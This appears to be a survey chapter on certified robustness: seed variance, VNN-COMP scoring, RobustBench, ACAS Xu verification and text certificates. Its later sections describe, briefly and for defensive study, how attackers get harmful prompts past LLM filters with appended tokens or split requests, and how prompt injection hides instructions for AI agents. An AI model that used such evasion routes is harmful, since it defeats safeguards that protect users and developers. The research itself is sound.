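A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each one once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points.

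Le and Cao repeated the experiment on a network that detects frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. They also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness. The largest gain in each was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. They conclude that gains of this size are likely unconvincing.

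The MNIST spread is real, but it does not support the conclusion. All eleven papers concern methods for making networks certifiable, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training. Their radius is also about 14 times smaller than 0.1, the smallest commonly used on MNIST. They chose radii where certified accuracy falls from high to low, and it falls steeply there, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Two networks whose certified radii differ by only 0.001, or 14%, can therefore differ by about 30 points in certified accuracy.

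The curve of certified accuracy against radius is much flatter for a network with certified training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, reports an MNIST network with certified accuracy of 95.7% at radius 0.2 and 93.0% at 0.3. At that slope, a 14% difference in radius around 0.3 would change certified accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

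The Mars results are weaker still. With 100 images, chance differences in which images each network certifies can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, close to the 4.9 to 6.3 measured at five of the six radii. Le and Cao tested for significance at the sixth radius, where the spread was largest. The standard deviation there exceeded the second-largest gain in their survey, 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.046. That result would not be significant after correcting for the choice of the most extreme of six radii.

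Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to see whether seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. They read the low figure as poor generalisation, but it could equally mean that 50 images are too few to rank ten similar networks.

### Seeds in certified training

Mao and colleagues measured the spread in certified training directly and found it far smaller. They trained each method with three seeds, and the standard deviations in certified accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.68 points. On MNIST at 0.3 the largest was 0.21, less than a hundredth of Le and Cao's figure. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate, so the true standard deviation could be several times larger, but it would still be far below Le and Cao's figure.

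Other papers also report some data on variation between seeds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, repeated their IBP runs and found that an interval of two standard deviations would not change their conclusions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose paper is one of the eleven in the survey, trained several MNIST networks five times each and called the standard deviations very small. Researchers may therefore have checked this variation even where they reported no confidence intervals. However, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also warn that plain IBP training varied a lot between architectures and initialisations. Their warning predates the improved initialisation of 2021, so seeds may have mattered more in early results.

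A spread of half a point does not cast doubt on an eight-point gain, such as MTL-IBP's lead over IBP at 2/255, but it matters at 8/255. There, five of the six methods in the common code certified between 34.9% and 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three seeds. Their standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.6, so no ranking of these five is reliable.

### Undisclosed choices

According to Mao and colleagues, the published figures they compared against were the best of three runs. For normally distributed results, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. At 8/255 this adds between 0.15 and 0.5 points, which in some cases is as much as the whole lead that newer methods had claimed over IBP. Comparing the best run of a new method with a single run of an old one can therefore show a gain even when the new method is no better.

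Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers do not report how the settings were tuned or whether the goal was clean accuracy, certified accuracy or some mixture. When such a paper reports only one setting per method, readers cannot tell whether a method is better or was just tuned for a different trade-off between the two.

Tuning on the test images also inflates results. Kaulen and colleagues tuned this way in their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method, and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of the drop may be due to training on fewer images, if the final networks were trained without the set-aside images.

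None of the three studies examined why researchers report results this way. Mao and colleagues say that earlier researchers under-tuned their settings "in order to show effectiveness against baselines", but they give no evidence about motives. Deliberate neglect of rival methods cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers under-tuned their own methods too. For example, Müller and colleagues took most of the settings for their own method, SABR, from an earlier paper on IBP, and SABR later gained more from tuning on TinyImageNet than IBP did.

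## Competitions and leaderboards

Competitions and leaderboards set equal conditions for comparison in advance, so they also influence what researchers work on. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, compares verifiers on a shared set of networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares trained networks under a standard set of attacks.

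### How VNN-COMP scores a verifier

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is typically local robustness at one image. The verifier must either report that the property holds or supply a counterexample. Related instances form a benchmark, and the rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, though two exceeded this in 2026. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers. Teams choose between three server types of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores but no GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used a GPU in 2026.

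According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for a timeout. A tool with 40 correct answers and one wrong one has 40 × 10 − 150 = 250 points. The organisers divide this by the best tool's points on the same benchmark and multiply by 100. If the best tool has 500 points, the tool with 250 scores 50; without its mistake it would have scored 80. A negative total counts as zero, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

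With this penalty, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 150 in 160 guesses are right, or about 94%. Tools get no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit, because the organisers dropped the time bonus in 2025.

Every benchmark has the same weight, regardless of how many instances it has. In 2026, one benchmark had 12 instances and another had 1,080, so each instance in the first was worth 90 times as much as one in the second. A team can therefore gain more by supporting a new type of network than by solving a few more instances of a familiar type.

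### Who chooses the problems

Participants submit many of the benchmarks, and possible users of verifiers submit others. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. A benchmark enters the main ("regular") track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into an extended track, which is scored separately.

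Teams propose and vote on the benchmarks, which gives them a reason to propose problems that suit their own tools and to vote against networks their tools cannot read. The 2026 results are only weak evidence that they do so. That year's main track included binary networks for recognising traffic signs, which had been in the extended track in 2025. Only three tools scored any points on them, so several teams must have voted for a benchmark where they scored nothing.

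The developers of α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, proposed seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN led third-placed PyRAT by an average of 38 points on those seven and 16 on the other 17. The larger lead is better explained by the difficulty of the seven benchmarks than by any advantage from having proposed them. The developers had filtered three of the seven to remove images that plain CROWN could certify, and the runner-up, from another university, scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN on the seven together.

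Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report also belong to competing teams, though none belong to the winning team. The competition limits the risk of bias by automating the evaluation and publishing the results and scoring scripts.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, won the main track in both years. The table gives main-track results for selected tools. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026, when there were 3,373 instances.

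| Tool | Score 2025 | Score 2026 | Instances solved 2026 | Penalties 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it beat every established verifier except α,β-CROWN. One of the developers, Stanley Bak, had worked on an earlier verifier for years, so the team had experience in the field. Still, the result suggests that the main techniques are now documented well enough for an AI tool to implement most of them.

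SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if those fail. It solved 46% of all instances, including 149 of 150 in a malware detection benchmark. Benchmarks this easy can no longer distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. Smaller networks were sometimes harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 instances on two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and it failed on 40 of 200 for a pair of CIFAR-100 networks. The proposers had removed the easy images, so these shares are not certified accuracies.

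Networks with certified training also remain hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six of them with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on another 14.3%. A better verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by up to 14 points without retraining. At 8/255, the possible gain was under 1.5 points. Kaulen turned 60 of these cases, including some of the timeouts, into a benchmark for 2026, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

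When scores are added up, a few benchmarks can decide the winner. Vibecheck would have won if it had matched the best tool on two of them, the traffic signs and the vision transformers. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar weakness in tests of language models in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* For one suite of 24 tasks, they calculated how many tasks a developer must train on to put a model in first place. The median was 13 if the leaderboard averages scores, but 22 if it ranks models by how many rivals they beat on each task. VNN-COMP would have had the same winner under either method, because α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck on nine benchmarks, lost on two and tied on 13.

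### Correct answers without proofs

The competition rewards correct answers, but its organizers usually have no independent way to tell which ones are correct. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false claim that a property holds therefore earns full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026 without proving that properties hold. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes near the most promising samples, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the VGG-16 benchmark, a program that always answered "holds" would also have got full marks, because all 18 properties were true.

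On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which PGD found adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight false properties. Its perfect score on the vision transformers may be a real advance, but there is no good reason to trust it without a checkable proof.

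Two benchmarks address this problem directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN earned 590 points for solving 59 of the 60 instances but lost 150 for getting the other wrong, which left it with 440. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, so it won with 530. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

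### The stricter counterexample check

Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, but rounding can affect both checks. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted near misses of up to 0.000001. α,β-CROWN won both. Accepting near misses raised SobolBox's penalties from 55 to 437, because the additional counterexamples contradicted many of its findings that properties held.

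Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can be true as stated but false once a tolerance is allowed. Under the 2026 rules, the submitted input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers compute the network's output in a fixed software environment. If that output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise other tools.

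Suppose a property requires an output to stay above zero, and its true minimum is 0.00005. A verifier that proves this earns 10 points. A tool that submits the minimum as a counterexample also earns 10, although its answer is wrong. This scoring rule is a compromise that protects correct proofs but rewards some false alarms.

Such details can change the rankings. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. If the answers penalized there had counted as timeouts, it would have finished third instead of fourth. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years, but it received only five penalties in 2025 under the zero-tolerance ranking. If the listing is accurate, the new checks or file format probably caused most of the increase.

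### AutoAttack and RobustBench

RobustBench tests networks instead of verifiers, mainly with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual training loss, and the other uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5.2, 3.1 and 1.2, this ratio is 2.1/4.0 = 0.525, and it stays the same if a defender multiplies every score by 100. This removes one way that rescaled scores can defeat an attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients and changes random square patches of the image to see what lowers the margin.

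The fixed settings prevent a defender from choosing a weak attack, but a defence can still be designed around a known test. RobustBench therefore bars defences that only make gradient-based attacks fail. It exempts defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established for each model.

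*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack with a different design, matches AutoAttack's results. This is some outside evidence that AutoAttack works well on the leading models, but both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 has risen by about four percentage points since 2023. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 baseline at 43.21%. An older copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query* has two 2023 entries at the top, with 71.07% and 70.69%. Bunzel gives the 2026 record as 75.28%.

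Leaderboards make results comparable by testing models at the same radius and with the same attack, but a fixed test also encourages researchers to pursue small gains on it. The scores of the two leading entries of 2023 differed by only 38 of the 10,000 test images. Both models were trained on 50 million generated images, 1,000 times the number of real images in the training set. The leaderboard disclosed this in a note, but its "extra data" column did not count generated images. Teams with more computing power can therefore climb the ranking without a better training method.

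### No ranking for certified training

Neither VNN-COMP nor RobustBench ranks certified training methods. VNN-COMP compares verifiers on networks it supplies. RobustBench concentrates on empirical robustness and refers readers elsewhere for verified methods, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It does accept certified networks, and lists one from 2019 among its CIFAR-10 models. But it ranks networks by their accuracy under attack, which doesn't reflect how easy they are to certify. At 8/255, for example, De Palma's uncertifiable teacher would rank above his certified student.

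A certified leaderboard would also be harder to run fairly, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit. The repeat studies dealt with this, but each covers only one point in time. One solution would be to combine the two institutions, with researchers submitting trained networks and the organisers running several leading verifiers on each.

### Can AI agents break defences?

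Standard attacks do not replace adaptive ones, which take expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can do this work by giving language models the code of published defences and of simpler ones resembling homework exercises. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the simpler defences but only 37% of the published ones.

Results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. A test with only exercises would have missed most of the difference between the two models. The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had reported a best result of 21% on real defences in March, and that figure rose by 16 points within months.

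AI coding tools have improved considerably since then, as Vibecheck's result suggests, and current agents would probably do better. If they become reliable, a conference could run one on every submitted defence and rely less on volunteers to break defences after publication.

### Exposing false claims and narrowing the field

The best argument for standard tests is that AutoAttack exposed many false claims of robustness in 2020 without needing a new attack for each defence. It remains in wide use, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. Its main disadvantage is computing time. To reduce it, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested only a quarter of the images and obtained scores about half a point above the leaderboard's.

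Critics who say that benchmarks narrow the field point to what the benchmarks leave out. *Auto-ART* tests ten RobustBench models under several norms and argues that this exposes failures hidden by testing under only one. That is plausible, since robustness carries over poorly between norms, but some of its radii are too large to be informative. Its largest ℓ∞ radius, 0.3, is nearly three times the radius at which the perturbation balls around some CIFAR-10 images of different classes begin to overlap. Bunzel objects to the loss of clean accuracy, which RobustBench lists but does not use for ranking. Even when he compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, he finds that the robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy.

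It is less clear that the leaderboard caused this concentration. Mądry and colleagues were using CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2017, before AutoAttack existed, so RobustBench adopted an existing convention. It may have reinforced that convention, but nobody can observe what researchers would have studied otherwise. The benefit of standard tests can be measured directly as the difference between claimed and remeasured accuracy. On this evidence, standard tests have done more good than harm, and adding norms and radii to them makes more sense than abandoning them.

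VNN-COMP shows that a shared test can be broad. Its main track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks in a year and covers power grids, flight control and malware as well as photographs. But the problems and competing tools change each year, so α,β-CROWN's scores of 1,566.9 and 2,344.0 cannot show how much it improved. The organisers are considering a set of benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

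## Reports from applications and from failed certificates

Reluplex was tested in 2017 on neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system meant for unmanned aircraft. VNN-COMP now uses these networks as a benchmark. The case is useful because the published results include refuted properties and unfinished checks as well as proofs.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

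ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The original design looked up advisories in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

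Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that simulations cannot rule out faults in a network that accepts a continuous range of inputs. They wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to check each one on the networks it applied to.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the score for "clear" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
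| 2: "clear" is never the worst-rated advisory under similar conditions | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 and 4: never "clear" if the intruder is directly ahead | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7: never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: only "clear" or "weak left" after "weak left", if the vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

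Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The finished cases took about ten days of computing.

Only one of the two refuted properties revealed a fault in a network. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so "clear" can get the worst score after a turn advisory. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, which means the property itself was wrong. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

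Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. The proofs took much longer at larger radii. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to 4 hours at 0.1. For another input, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 but found an adversarial example at 0.05.

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. Proving that an aircraft avoids collisions by following the advisories would also require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

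### From hours to seconds

VNN-COMP now applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other properties to one network. This makes 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all of them, including the five that Reluplex had not finished. Kaulen and colleagues report that the property holds in 139 instances and is violated in 47. The number of violations is not comparable with the 2017 figure, because the competition applies some properties to networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded for those properties.

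The first 45 instances in the published results appear to cover property 1. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved this property. α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds per network, of which about 6 were start-up time, and nnenum usually took less than 3 seconds. Better hardware explains part of the speedup, since α,β-CROWN ran on a recent GPU and nnenum on a server with 64 virtual processor cores.

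Researchers at George Mason University, who consider many established benchmarks too easy or too hard, now use ACAS Xu to build new ones. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances in a benchmark they built from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. Verification time is thus no longer a serious obstacle for the original ACAS Xu networks, but it still depends on how a network computes its function.

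### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The three networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP are a well-documented industrial example. By predicting wear from sensor readings, they would let an operator replace a part when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. The company wants to verify three kinds of property:

- The prediction changes little when between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%.
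- It moves in the right direction when the readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- It stays within an expected range for given ranges of inputs.

In 2025, six of the seven tools in the main track settled all 62 instances, proving 39 and refuting 23. A script generates many of the properties around random data points and varies how demanding they are, so a refutation does not necessarily reveal a fault. Collins Aerospace presents the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, so the benchmark is not evidence that any aircraft already relies on a verified network.

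New aircraft systems need approval from a certification authority, which in Europe is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) as evidence that a trained network behaves as intended. EASA's guidance accepts such proofs as one form of evidence but does not require them.

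Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation norm, radius or minimum certified accuracy. The certificates mentioned in the Act are documents in which an assessment body confirms that a system meets the legal requirements, rather than proofs of robustness.

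So neither EASA's guidance nor Article 15 requires a robustness certificate. A developer could submit one as evidence, but would still have to argue that the certificate's threat model matches the changes the system will face in use. These examples are consistent with Cullen and colleagues' statement that certification research remains at a low level of technological readiness.

### Certificates for short texts

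Certificates for text need a different threat model, because an attacker can't change a word by 8/255 as they can a pixel value. One option is to let the attacker replace words with synonyms. If each of the 20 words in a sentence has five possible replacements, there are 6²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A verifier cannot try them all, but it can use interval bounds. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the verifier draws a box around the lists for a word and its synonyms and passes the boxes through the network.

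In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with such bounds. On film reviews, their model was 75% accurate against word substitutions found by an attack, compared with 8% for a normally trained model.

Smoothing can also protect text classifiers against changed words. One version hides most of the words at random, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many copies masked this way. Suppose a text has 40 words, each copy keeps four of them, and the attacker changes two. The chance that a copy contains neither changed word is (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or 81%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 19% of the votes, so a class that had 70% keeps at least 51% and still wins. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used random masking to certify over half of the news texts in one dataset against any change to five words.

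The safeNLP benchmark, which VNN-COMP used in 2025, covers whole sentences. It has two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other is for medical queries. The benchmark's designers generated misspelt, reworded and paraphrased versions of each sentence, and a language model converted each version to a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these lists.

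α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances. It proved 433 and refuted 647, although the designers had trained the classifiers on attacks within these boxes. The refutations may exaggerate the weakness, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also has gaps, since a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. And it covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that converts the sentences to numbers.

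### Erasing part of a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which protects a filter that blocks harmful prompts. An attacker may try to get a harmful request past the filter by adding nonsense to the end. Erase-and-check removes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on each version. If the filter flags any version, the prompt is blocked.

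The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that flags the original will therefore block the attacked prompt too, whatever the attacker added. With a limit of 20 tokens and the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably caught over 90% of harmful prompts.

The extra checks can cause false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of safe texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks will block about 19% of safe prompts. The versions of a prompt are similar and their errors overlap, so the real rate should be lower. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. Removing up to three tokens from a 50-token prompt in every possible way takes 20,876 checks, including one of the full prompt.

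### Harm has no formal definition

These certificates all protect a choice among a few classes. A chatbot writes free text, and its developers want it never to produce anything harmful. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this goal lacks two definitions that a certificate needs.

Success is harder to define for an attack on a language model than for one on an image classifier. A program can check whether a classifier predicted the wrong class, but whether a text is harmful depends on context and judgement. Researchers used to search answers for particular phrases, and now they often use another language model as a judge. The judge can make mistakes or be attacked itself, and a defence that uses a similar filter may score well without stopping the prompts that the judge misses.

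The other is a limit on the attacker. For images, the limit follows from the task. Turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack, so the radius is kept small enough that the correct label stays the same. A chatbot should not give harmful answers to any prompt, so there is no natural radius. Attackers may use role play, very long inputs or nonsense strings, and with access to the weights they can also retrain the model. Some cases are unclear even in principle, such as when a model reveals nothing new because it only repeats a harmful text that the user gave it.

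Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "little hope" of building defences for language models on principled foundations. They note that researchers could respond by defining narrower problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes in a sentence. They recommend studying such well-defined subproblems in scientific work.

Erase-and-check shows that this can work. It assumes the attacker adds at most d tokens, and it defines a harmful prompt as one that the filter flags before the attack. The certificate therefore gives no protection when the filter fails to recognise the original request as harmful. An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which leaves no harmful prompt for the filter to find.

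Precise properties are easier to find for AI agents that act through other software. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of such an attack is often clear and measurable, such as making the agent send an email. An ordinary program can enforce the property "the agent sends email only to addresses the user has approved" by checking the address before sending. A proof about the language model would remain difficult, because the hidden instructions can still take any form, but the check works without such a proof.

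### How rounding breaks a proof

A proof of a precisely stated property can still be wrong if the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, because computers usually store a network's numbers to about seven significant digits and round after each operation.

Suppose a computer adds from left to right and rounds each result to three significant digits. The correct class has a score of 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, and the rival class has a score of 0.3 + 0.3 + 100. In exact arithmetic the scores are 100.8 and 100.6, so the correct class wins by 0.2. On the computer, the correct class scores 100, because each addition of 0.4 is rounded away. The rival scores 101, because 0.3 + 0.3 is 0.6 and 100.6 rounds up. The computer therefore picks the rival, even though a proof of the 0.2 margin would be correct for the exact network.

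Rounding errors can also make a verifier's result wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations from the original ones if it exceeded 0.000001. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness, so even the ACAS Xu results are not strictly proven.

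In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They searched for inputs that a complete verifier certified as robust but that had an adversarial example within the certified radius when the network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

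Such failures occur where the margin is very small, so one remedy is to certify an input only if the lower bound exceeds the largest possible rounding error. Some inputs would lose their certificates, since branch and bound normally stops as soon as a bound is positive. A verifier can also account for rounding in its bounds, as the developers of PyRAT say their tool does. Using exact arithmetic only in the verifier is not enough, because the deployed network would still round.

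### Verifying the program instead of the formula

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Tools for verifying ordinary software can do this in principle, but they have performed poorly on neural networks. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) tested six leading software verifiers on networks written in C. All six gave many incorrect verdicts relative to the number of correct ones, probably in part because they did not fully support C's mathematical functions. About half of the undecided cases were timeouts on the larger networks.

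*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduced a larger version with 912 instances and allowed 900 seconds for each. Only 3% of all verdicts were wrong, partly because most were inconclusive. Among definite verdicts, a quarter of those from the tool UAutomizer and over a third of those from another tool, Pinaka, were wrong.

Most of these tools' errors, however, would not have produced a false certificate. UAutomizer and Pinaka erred by reporting faults in safe programs. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring unsafe programs safe, at a rate of around 17%. Checking the evidence a verifier supplies does not fully solve the problem, because the checkers are software verifiers too and can make the same mistakes. The 3% figure also does not estimate how often dedicated tools such as α,β-CROWN issue false certificates, because those tools work differently.

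### The same input on two computers

Hardware can also change the result. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, as in the three-digit example. This explains why some counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2025 worked on a team's computer but not on the organisers'. Such cases are more likely when an attack stops as soon as the margin reaches zero, because the resulting input lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.

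The organisers' strict and tolerant rankings show how much these tiny differences mattered. All 50 SoundnessBench properties that year were false by design. The strict check still credited NeuralSAT with proving 12 of them and CORA with proving 18. With the tolerance, all 30 claims counted as errors.

On the safeNLP benchmark, under the strict check, SobolBox got credit for reporting 795 of the 1,080 properties as true, and α,β-CROWN got credit for reporting 647 as false, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 362 properties. With the tolerance, SobolBox's errors on this benchmark rose from 21 to 403, which accounts for the entire increase in its main-track errors.

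On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers, the tool NNV ranked first under the strict check, reporting 190 of 200 properties as true. With the tolerance, 19 of these answers counted as errors and its score fell to zero. Rounding probably did not cause these errors, because NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. But rounding hid them, since the counterexamples that would have exposed them narrowly failed the strict check on the organisers' machine.

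Some penalties under the tolerance, such as the two PyRAT received on a benchmark of indoor scenes, may be for correct proofs. This hardly matters for a deployed system. The margin is so small that new hardware may change the decision, so nobody should rely on it.

### Certified mistakes

A certificate can also be valid and still mislead its user. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the network's answer does not change, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a picture of a cat has a certified radius of 0.4. An attacker who changes the picture by 1.0 may make the network answer "dog", and the verifier may certify that answer at radius 0.5. Both certificates are valid, but the second gives the user no sign of the attack and may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

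Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify every input at a radius of about 0.34, although the classifier is useless.

This does not undermine certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the answer is also correct. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10%. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual interpretation of a certificate holds when the true class is known, as it is in most academic experiments. Their objection concerns deployed systems, where the true class is unknown.

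Even there, a certificate is more informative than they suggest. They argue that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. But suppose the attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certificate at radius ε. The original image must lie inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. The cat example falls outside this guarantee because the attacker moved the picture by 1.0, twice the radius of the certificate for "dog". The main difficulty is that a deployed system usually cannot enforce such a limit on attackers.

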